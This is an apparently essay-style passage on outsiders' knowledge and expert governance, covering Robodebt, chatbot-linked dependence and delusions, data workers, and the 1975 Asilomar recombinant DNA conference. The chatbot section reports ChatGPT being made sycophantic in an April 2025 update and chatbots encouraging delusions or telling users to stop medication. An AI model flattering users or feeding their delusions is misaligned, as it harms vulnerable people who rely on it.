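Collins and colleagues now treat the AIDS activists as an exception, because few outsiders can acquire that much science. They want scientists to learn from outsiders instead, by spending enough time with a group to become fluent in how its members talk about their work. They call this virtual diversity and propose it as a new norm of science.

Part of their case is that recruiting scientists from across society, though fair, would not have helped in Cumbria. Sheep farmers and specialists in radioactive fallout are both so few that hardly any of those specialists would come from a sheep farm, however open the profession was. They make an exception for fields such as primatology, where women paid attention to female animals that male researchers had neglected. Recruitment alone could supply that perspective because half the population could have brought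 it.

Their most encouraging example comes from Siribinha, a fishing village in north-eastern Brazil. Researchers who spent a long time with the fishers learned when the local fish spawn, and found that the official fishing restrictions fell at the wrong time of year. Correcting the dates helped both the fishers and conservation, and the fishers did not need to train as biologists.

One critic, Parthasarathy, answered with the case of Flint, Michigan, where residents complained about their water after the city began taking it from the Flint River. Marc Edwards, a lead specialist at Virginia Tech, concluded that the water was leaching lead from the pipes, and his intervention led the city to switch back to its old supply. But Parthasarathy argues that his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, including Legionnaires' disease. Collins and colleagues reply that Edwards solved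 part of the problem, and that a more complete practitioner of virtual diversity would have dealt with all the complaints. If every failure shows only that the scientist didn't listen well enough, it is hard to see what would count against the proposal.

The Flint case also raises Wynne's objection again. Under virtual diversity, scientists decide which outside knowledge to use, and a specialist in lead is likely to hear mainly the complaints about lead. Residents who think he has missed something need some standing to object, whether or not he agrees with them.

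### Knowing and being affected

A person can therefore claim to be heard on epistemic grounds, because they know something relevant to the decision, or on democratic grounds, because the decision affects them. In Wynne's broader version of the democratic claim, it is enough to be a citizen of the society that has to make the decision.

The farmers had both expertise and a stake in the outcome. To separate the two, Collins and Evans imagine that, just before Chernobyl, London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend retreat and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep, and with them many of the rights of a stakeholder, but they would have known nothing about grazing. The example separates expertise from ownership, though the farmers would still have had jobs and homes at stake.

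The two claims also need different procedures. An official can find out what affected people want through a survey or a vote, and those people can appoint a lawyer to speak for them. Collins and Evans argue that skill can't be delegated like this, because new problems keep coming up and the person with the skill has to be there to respond. Being wrong also affects the two claims differently. The parents who blamed MMR were wrong about the cause of autism, so their epistemic claim on that question failed, but they were still entitled to ask about a vaccine for their children and get a proper answer. Mbeki's elected office gave him the authority to set policy but did not make his beliefs about the drugs true.

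Even one person's knowledge and interests can favor different decisions. Collins and Evans give the example of a new quarry. People who live nearby know best how it would affect the area, and that knowledge will nearly always count against it. But those who work for a weekly wage may still want the quarry because it would bring jobs.

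## What do people affected by AI know that its developers miss?

The Cumbrian farmers knew a lot about grazing that the scientists needed, but very little about caesium. People affected by automated systems and AI may have similarly uneven knowledge. Three cases help show what they notice and miss: an Australian welfare scheme, chatbot users who became dependent or deluded, and the workers who label data and moderate content for technology companies.

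### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme automated arithmetic and used no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only an annual figure. The system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person got a bill unless they showed that they had not under-reported.

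The 2013 benefit rules show how this could create a false debt. Michael Klapdor of the Australian parliamentary library sets them out in *Raising the allowance income free area*. A single person without children received A$497 a fortnight. The first A$62 of earnings did not reduce the payment, but each dollar from there to A$250 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 by 60 cents.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,200 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. She owes nothing, but her tax record shows A$15,600 for the year, an average of A$600 a fortnight. Someone who earned that much each fortnight would lose A$94 of the benefit for income between A$62 and A$250, and A$210 for the rest, so the system calculates that she was overpaid A$304 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights,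 the debt comes to A$3,952. A ten per cent recovery fee, which the system at first added automatically if she did not respond, would raise it to A$4,347.

In practice the system averaged earnings over whatever period the employer reported to the tax office, so accurate dates would have saved her, but employers' dates were often too imprecise. Glenn's (2017) report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday and whose employer reports a single period from the first day worked to the last.

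Averaging works for someone on a steady salary, but the Australian officials applied it to people with irregular earnings, much as the scientists had applied a model that worked on clay soil to peat. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the government's data for the later royal commission, reported on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that fewer than one in ten benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, and among young people fewer than 3% did.

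This mistake was much easier to spot than the one about peat because it required no chemistry. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. She said it was "really obvious" that the agency had averaged her income over the whole year, and to see this she only had to remember when she had worked. Her court case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

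But people in government had noticed the problem before recipients did. The department's guidelines already warned that averaging could give the wrong result if someone had worked for part of the year or had an uneven income, and allowed staff to use it only as a last resort. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. That same year, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), an assistant director, Tenille Collins, expressed reservations about the lack of testing. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

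In a pilot that year, only about 2% of people appealed. When the department wrote up the results, reviewers had finished eight of those appeals and had changed or cancelled the debt in seven, mostly because of small miscalculations. A low appeal rate offers little reassurance that the debts are accurate if people don't know how the agency calculated them. Many of those who later complained to the Ombudsman had not realised that the system would average their income.

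The department then expanded from about 20,000 investigations a year to a planned 783,000. It also stopped asking employers for payroll records, so recipients had to find their own payslips, sometimes from five or six years earlier. The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints between November 2016 and January 2017. Glenn found that the department had never modelled how many debts would be too high, but he still called the debts accurate "based on the information which is available" to it at the time. According to The Canberra Times' *department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*, a member of his staff later testified that her team had worried about averaging and could not persuade him to include this concern.

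The scheme continued until late 2019. The government later reimbursed about 430,000 debts, worth more than A$720 million, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet submission, and the other the Ombudsman.

So missing local knowledge only partly explains Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consult frontline staff and advocacy groups before making such changes. Consultation would probably have helped, but officials who could set aside their own lawyers' advice could have set aside the advocates' advice too. The recipients contributed mainly by continuing to complain and eventually going to court, where the government had to answer.

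Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that disasters usually happen after organisations fail to act on hazards their own people knew about. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy, and the title plays on Ralph Nader's 1965 book about unsafe cars.) Their examples include Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. From the technology industry, they cite Frances Haugen's testimony that Facebook, now Meta, ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls' mental health. They doubt that appointing an official critic achieves much unless the critic has independence, information and some influence over the decision.

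After a disaster, it is nearly always possible to find someone who warned of it, and Kroll and colleagues don't count the warnings that no disaster followed. They also reject concern about hypothetical future AI systems as a distraction. This is hard to reconcile with their use of Challenger, where the engineers were right to worry about something that had not happened yet, although those engineers had an existing shuttle to examine.

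### Chatbots, dependence and delusions

Public warnings about chatbots came largely from families. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after talking for six weeks to a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without it. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 Miles Klee's *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, in *Rolling Stone*, collected accounts from people whose partners or relatives had developed grandiose spiritual beliefs while using ChatGPT.

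OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had foreseen part of this. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the company noted that some early testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and it called for more research on emotional reliance. In March 2025 the company and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with about 1,000 people, in which heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot.

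But OpenAI did not announce until 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm. The announcement came two years and seven months after the Belgian report and almost six months after the *Rolling Stone* article. Anthropic seems to have been slightly earlier, since it said in September 2025 that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was less likely to encourage delusional thinking.

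An episode in between suggests why ordinary testing missed the problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT strikingly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users noticed almost at once, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its automated tests had looked good and that users who tried the update in advance had seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. An average rating will look fine if most people enjoy flattery and a few are seriously harmed by it.

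People outside the families could also have seen the danger. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He based the question on his knowledge of psychosis and on how realistic the conversations felt. A specialist from another field might have helped, as with the ecologists in Cumbria.

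Users themselves are not always good witnesses either. A person who believes that a chatbot has revealed a divine mission to them is unlikely to report this as a fault, so a partner or parent usually raises the alarm. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost something like a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users knew what the model meant to them, but that doesn't settle whether it was good for them.

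Families also can't tell from one case whether the chatbot caused the illness. Someone who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot at all hours because of the illness, and might have become just as ill without the chatbot. Parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for autism had the same difficulty. But the family of a chatbot user can often read the conversation. If the chatbot told the person to stop taking their medication, the family can see that it failed, whatever caused the psychosis.

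Estimating how common such cases are requires usage data, which interviews with families cannot supply. OpenAI estimated in its October announcement that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. The estimate does not show how many of these people were ill before they started using ChatGPT, and outsiders can't easily check it because OpenAI holds the conversations.

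### The workers behind the models

Data workers label the examples from which models learn, and content moderators remove violent or abusive material from online platforms. Both can suffer injuries that engineers far away never see. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), Billy Perrigo's investigation for *Time*, described people who had labelled passages about sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. All four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

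The danger was already known by then. A moderator had sued Facebook over psychological trauma in 2018, and the company agreed in 2020 to pay US$52 million to American moderators. OpenAI's contractor in Kenya began the labelling work in late 2021, so anyone who had followed the Facebook case could have expected the injuries. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. They were taking part in a lawsuit, so the figure is a poor guide to how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but it is hard to dismiss as a few people's complaints.

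These workers also know things about the data. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) describes an experiment in which people labelled Twitter posts to help predict violence between gangs. Community members recognised details about gangs that graduate students in social work missed, even though community members had helped train the students. It is unclear whether the better labels would have produced a better model. The paper also cites Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, who found that AI developers treated field workers as mere data collectors, although the workers understood problems with the data that the developers did not.

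Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 papers on building machine-learning systems, nearly all of which mention experts. In 51 of them, the researchers never defined who counted as an expert or non-expert, and in 29 Díaz and Smith could not infer a definition. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Where researchers did give a basis for expertise, it was usually a qualification or a profession.

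Developers mostly asked experts with recognised credentials to label data, supply facts or check results. Díaz and Smith counted only four instances in which experts helped decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. A doctor brought in to label data can do little if she thinks the system is predicting the wrong thing. Even these experts seldom get a say in such decisions, and a data worker paid by the task has much less chance of one.

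Díaz and Smith call their review's findings a snapshot because they searched only the titles of papers, for phrases such as "domain expert". Most of the papers describe specialised tools, such as systems for analysing hospital ventilators, so the results may not apply to companies that build chatbots.

### Different questions about the same machine

Affected people sometimes ask a different question about a system, even when they have no extra facts about it. LaRosa (2026), in *Curated information frameworks and the Governance of artificial intelligence*, asked interviewees what it would mean for an apple-picking robot under development in the north-western United States to be reliable. An engineer spoke of performance within mechanical tolerances, a grower wanted to know the return on investment, and farmworkers commonly asked, "Will it hurt me?"

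A robot that picks nearly every apple could pass the engineer's test but still fail the farmworkers' if nobody nearby can predict how its arm will swing. LaRosa concludes that developers should work out with each group what information it needs, and keep revising it. Her study doesn't test whether publishing the robot's performance data would bridge the gap, because she assumed in advance that it would not. It does make a good case for asking farmworkers what to measure before the engineers settle on a success rate.

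Consulting people can also be a formality. Kroll and colleagues cite an empirical study of the US AI industry which found that companies mostly consult people late in development, look for concerns that matter commercially, and rarely include people who are affected by a product but don't use it. Their more hopeful example is ORES, a system that scores edits on Wikipedia. Volunteer editors could test early versions, adjust settings and relabel the training data, and they fixed many errors and biases. Wikipedia's editors were unusually well placed to do this because they could open an edit and see whether its score made sense.

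### Which harms can users see?

People are good at spotting errors they can check against their own lives, such as a debt for months when they had no job, but much worse at spotting plausible falsehoods about other things. Illingworth (2026), in *Slow AI*, draws on the Cumbrian case to argue that companies wrongly treat distrust of AI as a lack of AI literacy. But he also writes that local knowledge is not always right, and a game he built shows one of its limits. Players try to tell real academic references from ones an AI made up, and most do about as well as if they had guessed. Specialists can miss invented references too, and in 2025 more than a hundred got past the reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

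Unfair treatment of a group can be invisible to every member of it. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped American health providers choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used this as a measure of how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been worried about bias and still missed it. A patient would have been unlikely to notice it either, because nothing in one person's treatment reveals that a white patient with the same score is healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem in 2019 by comparing the scores and medical records of thousands of patients.

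Someone still has to think of making the comparison. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, are less accurate on dark skin. Patients can't feel a wrong reading. Earlier researchers had measured the error but considered it acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration didn't issue a formal alert until 2021, and Kroll and colleagues credit much of the work behind it to Black engineers, who make up about 5% of US engineers. They had the training to measure the error and may have been less willing to accept it because of their background.

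Identifying Robodebt's faults also required both kinds of observer. Some critics claimed that the scheme had a 20% error rate, but Glenn explained that this was the share of people who turned out to owe nothing after the department contacted them, and that it had been about the same under the old manual process. The figure didn't measure errors in the averaged debts given to people who never replied. Recipients could say with confidence that their own debts were wrong, but it took Whiteford's analysis of government records to show that averaging was unsuitable for nearly everyone.

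Developers and outside testers have the clearest advantage over users in finding faults that have not yet appeared in ordinary use, because a user can't look inside a model and may never type the request that would reveal a dangerous ability. The people affected are better placed to notice harms that build up over weeks at home or at work, because a test that lasts a few minutes will not show a marriage breaking down or a moderator who has stopped sleeping.

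## What did the 1975 Asilomar conference decide, and what did it leave out?

The biologists who first combined genes from different species were the first to warn that it might be dangerous. Hardly anyone outside their laboratories could have warned of it, because the organisms that worried them did not exist yet. In 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume them. The meeting became the standard example of scientific self-governance, in which researchers set the rules for their own risky work. STS scholars more often cite it for what the researchers kept off the agenda.

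### Berg's experiment

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, using some enzymes to cut the DNA at particular points and others to seal the pieces together. They usually join the gene of interest to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it multiplies, so a flask of bacteria soon contains billions of copies.

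The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid and grow it in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Mertz wanted to copy altered pieces of the virus this way and return them to mammalian cells, to learn what the viral genes did and how they contributed to tumours (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

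But *E. coli* lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, fearing that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus would escape and spread from person to person. Donald Fredrickson, who later directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) and quotes Pollack comparing the situation to the time before Hiroshima.

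Berg at first saw no real danger. Many people had already received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine, with no sign that it had given them cancer. But he consulted other scientists and by the end of the year had decided not to put SV40 DNA into bacteria. By then his colleague David Jackson had joined that DNA to a plasmid in a test tube. In 1972 Mertz made more of the hybrid DNA by a much easier method, then destroyed it in a steriliser.

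Laboratory habits gave some grounds for worry. Biologists commonly sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to stop the liquid. Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and the tests showed that all of them had been exposed to the virus, although Yi reports no illnesses.

### From a phone call to a moratorium

In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, at Berg's suggestion, to discuss the dangers of working with tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of the viruses they studied had caused cancer in a human, but they disagreed about how much danger was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale said that the lives saved by a cure for cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, answered that the dead could easily include people who had nothing to do with the experiments and would get none of the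 credit.

That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, revealed that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and grown the result in *E. coli*. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the hazards. Within months, Boyer and Cohen, working with Berg's student John Morrow, had put frog DNA into bacteria. Other laboratories began asking for the materials, and some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg says in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

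The academy put Berg in charge of the committee. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Watson, Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was making plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses, as Mertz had planned to do. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists".

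The signatories admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that the pause would prevent some worthwhile experiments. No law backed the request. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied.

Much of the framing was in place by the time the letter appeared. The letter described the problem as one of biological hazards and proposed that the people doing the research meet to solve it.

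### Four days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, of whom 21 were journalists. The other 134, nearly all scientists but including four lawyers, came from universities, government bodies and a few companies. Berg settled the final invitation list.

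David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the meeting by warning the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. For most of three days they listened to technical talks and argued over proposals from working groups. One group presented a long list of precautions for experiments with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had too little. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the kind of restrictions the group proposed.

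Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did most to break the deadlock. He promoted biological containment, which meant crippling the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants did not know how dangerous any particular hybrid would be, but this uncertainty would matter less if the bacteria carrying it could not survive in the gut. Some participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria.

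### The lawyers and the vote

On the third evening, the lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described the lawsuits that could follow an accident and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with the final say over recombinant DNA research. Berg later recalled that the lawyers had "put the fear of God into the audience", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). In an article that the Genetic Literacy Project republished as *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists recalls being asked to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if something escaped.

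Fredrickson writes that the talks strengthened the scientists' resolve to unite and show that they could finish what they had started. This is plausible, because until then a researcher who disliked the proposed rules could hope there would be none, and Dworkin made that seem unlikely and personally risky. But the evidence is mostly people's later memories, and there were other pressures. The organisers had to produce something by noon the next day, and many participants wanted to get back to their experiments.

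Another lawyer, Alexander Capron, had less effect. He told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. They responded to the threat of outside regulation by agreeing on their own rules, without inviting anyone else to help write them.

The organisers worked through the night on a draft. In the morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with appropriate safeguards, then argued over the details until lunch. When Berg called for a final show of hands, Cohen protested that he could not support a text he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and Watson. Anderson voted in favour, but only because he had not had time to think the text through and wanted to leave the matter open. The agreement was real but hurried. The next day the NIH's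 new advisory committee adopted the provisional text as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Matching containment to risk

The organisers published a revised version that June, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). It set out two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. Containment means barriers that keep a hazard inside the laboratory. Physical containment covers the room, the equipment and how people work, while biological containment relies on weakened bacteria and on plasmids or viruses that cannot easily pass to other hosts.

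The statement has four levels, and each keeps the precautions of the level before.

| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates a mist | Existing strains allowed until safer ones are available |
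| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, lower air pressure indoors so that air leaks in and not out | Only strains with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, a change of clothes, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Only rigorously tested strains that can grow nowhere else |

Experiments that combined DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only minimal containment. Frog DNA normally required low containment. DNA from mammals and birds required moderate containment until researchers had fully characterised it, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The organisers wanted researchers to postpone some experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

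They had no equivalent of a toxicologist's animal tests to base these ratings on, and wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The rule for animal viruses shows how much depended on judgment. The working group on viruses first thought that existing strains and moderate-risk laboratories would be enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, filed a minority report saying that researchers should wait for safer strains. A day later the group unanimously endorsed biological as well as physical containment, and the final rule was close to what Lewis had wanted.

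On 23 June 1976 the NIH replaced the interim rules with detailed guidelines. It numbered the levels of physical containment P1 to P4, and AI companies later borrowed the idea of numbered levels. It also rated the bacteria from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain so weakened that no more than about one in 100 million survived laboratory tests simulating conditions outside the lab. An EK3 strain also had to pass tests in animals or people. A researcher could make up for a less secure laboratory by using weaker bacteria.

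If Mertz had wanted to revive her experiment under the 1975 statement, she would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria, because SV40 was an animal virus. The organisers allowed purified pieces of a tumour virus into ordinary bacteria if the pieces demonstrably could not make cells cancerous. But Mertz wanted to study how the virus caused tumours, so the pieces that interested her most would not have qualified. She would have had to wait, because the weakened strains were still under development. In 1976 the NIH set stricter rules, which required either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain, and it did not approve the first EK2 strain until the end of that year.

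### What the organisers left out

The most prominent STS criticism of these rules is that they cover only laboratory accidents. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha accuse the conference of a "narrow imagination of risk" and list the subjects it neglected. The list is mostly accurate, but the subjects were missing for different reasons, which affects how much the organisers are to blame.

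The organisers openly excluded biological weapons from the discussion. In his opening remarks, Baltimore called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but said that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). The plasmid group still wanted the conference to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left this out of their draft, and the published statement does not mention weapons. For the final session, Cobb draws on the account of the historian Susan Wright, who listened to the tapes. When someone asked about the omission from the draft, Baltimore said it was a conscious decision, because the participants were split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry.

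South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) gives another reason: the organisers said the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. This seems doubtful because, according to Cobb, Baltimore learned what the convention covered from an arms control official shortly after the conference. The Soviet Union had signed the convention and had already started a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

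The organisers also excluded the genetic engineering of humans, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They can't have overlooked it, because at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 about eighty people had argued with Berg until midnight about the ethics of genetic engineering, when he would have preferred to discuss health hazards. Jasanoff and her co-authors overstate slightly when they say that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics, since the organisers' report lists "ethical and legal concerns" as one of five subject areas. But the programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), provided only for a "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned". The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), says that the conference dealt with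 "the means, not the ends".

Deliberate release means putting altered organisms outdoors on purpose, for example by planting modified crops. Jasanoff and her co-authors write that the scientists did not consider it because they felt unable to assess or manage the risks reliably. The summary statement does not give this reason, but the organisers wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. Their safeguards, such as airlocks and weakened bacteria, were also designed to keep organisms contained, which does not work for an organism that has to live in a field to be useful. John Marken, a researcher at Caltech, made a similar point when he told Greenfieldboyce (2025) about bacteria that could live in concrete and repair its cracks. The NIH prohibited deliberate release in 1976.

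Jasanoff and her co-authors are wrong to say that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion. The organisers wrote that large-scale work seemed riskier and needed stricter containment. They asked researchers to put off growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product, and warned that serious problems might arise later from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. They did postpone the subject, and perhaps gave it too little time.

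The most awkward omission was the patent application that Stanford filed on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the conference. Yi writes that Berg knew about it. He had reservations about patenting academic work and was not one of the inventors. But according to the South Seattle Emerald, which summarises an article by Cobb in *Nature*, Berg kept quiet because the news would have made the conference look like a way to get the moratorium lifted so that the inventors could profit. The patent eventually earned about $255 million for the two universities and the inventors, Boyer and Cohen, who both spoke at Asilomar. The other participants were being asked to trust their colleagues' judgment of the risks, and would surely have wanted to know about the application.

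The effects on farmers probably did not occur to anyone. The programme included a talk on the misuse of antibiotics in agriculture, and a plant scientist discussed problems that the new technique might solve. But there is no sign that anyone asked who would own modified seed or what it would cost, and no farmers' organisation was there to raise these questions. This omission is the easiest to forgive, because commercial modified crops were still two decades away.

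The narrow agenda can reasonably be defended. The participants had three and a half days and could barely agree on technical matters such as pipetting and plasmids. A debate on biological warfare or human genetic engineering would probably have used up the time and left them with no agreed way to end the moratorium. Molecular biologists also had no special expertise in those subjects. Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, also thinks the organisers needed to exclude future military, industrial and medical uses of the technology, but she means this as a criticism.

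The defence is weaker for the choice of scientists, because the conference had too few of the right experts even on laboratory accidents. Anderson complained that only a handful of participants had ever handled dangerous microbes, and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris regretted the absence of ecologists with a global point of view. The British government later made much the same mistake in Cumbria, when it relied on physicists and did not ask people who knew about peat.

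According to Fredrickson's summary, the historian Sheldon Krimsky thought the organisers could instead have asked infectious disease organisations to nominate participants, and sought out environmental and occupational health groups. Krimsky conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. That risk seems small with infection specialists, who would have been discussing the same question as everyone else.

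On the third day, the participants received an open letter from nine members of Science for the People, an activist group that included working molecular biologists. The nine did not trust molecular biologists to regulate recombinant DNA technology alone and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter, and Sydney Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away. Paul Berg had invited one of the nine, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, who did not attend. Another, Jonathan King of MIT, said it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-winger among 150 people.

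## Did scientists' self-governance of genetic engineering work?

Paul Berg thought self-governance worked. In *Nature* in 2008, he credited the Asilomar conference with letting geneticists push research to its limits without endangering public health. His critics in STS, who don't claim that anyone fell ill, argue that the scientists kept control of their field by leaving out questions that mattered to other people, and lost the public's trust as a result.

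### The safety record

Berg and Maxine Singer, who had helped him organise the conference, looked back on it twenty years later in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). By then scientists had done millions of experiments, with no documented harm to public health. The authorities had started with strict rules and relaxed them as researchers learned more about the modified organisms. Most experiments no longer fell under any regulation, and good high schools taught the technique. Berg and Singer thought other regulators should copy this approach. They complained that officials sometimes regulate an environmental hazard only after it has done dramatic damage, and sometimes keep strict rules long after learning that a risk is minimal.

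Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth concluded that there was no serious risk of the laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into a dangerous gut bacterium, but according to Fredrickson the rules did not loosen substantively until the end of 1978.

It's hard to give the rules much credit for the absence of an epidemic. Berg and Singer concede that the overwhelming view in 1995 was that the scientists who had said there was no risk were right. If airlocks and weakened bacteria had been preventing real harm, people should have started to fall ill once most laboratories stopped using them. So the record is good evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA work is safe, but weak evidence that scientists govern themselves well. It also can't show whether the rules mattered for the riskier experiments that stayed under regulation.

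Fredrickson thinks nobody should judge the conference by what happened later, whether that is the absence of harm or the benefits of the research. This seems right, since a family that insures its house hasn't wasted its money if there is no fire. Given what the organisers knew in 1975, they handled the risk of laboratory accidents fairly well, because they were cautious when they had few data and chose rules that were easy to loosen.

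"Self-governance" is also a slightly misleading name for what followed, because scientists drafted the rules but the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke them. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth note in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important* that people recognised at the time that the guidelines had little relevance to private companies, which did not depend on those grants.

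### Policy made in private

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The charge of privacy is not quite fair, since journalists attended the whole meeting, although they had to hold their stories until it ended. Kennedy was probably more bothered that nobody who lived next to a laboratory had a vote.

In a 2015 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha quote Kennedy and warn against using Asilomar as the model for governing gene editing. They organise their case around four themes.

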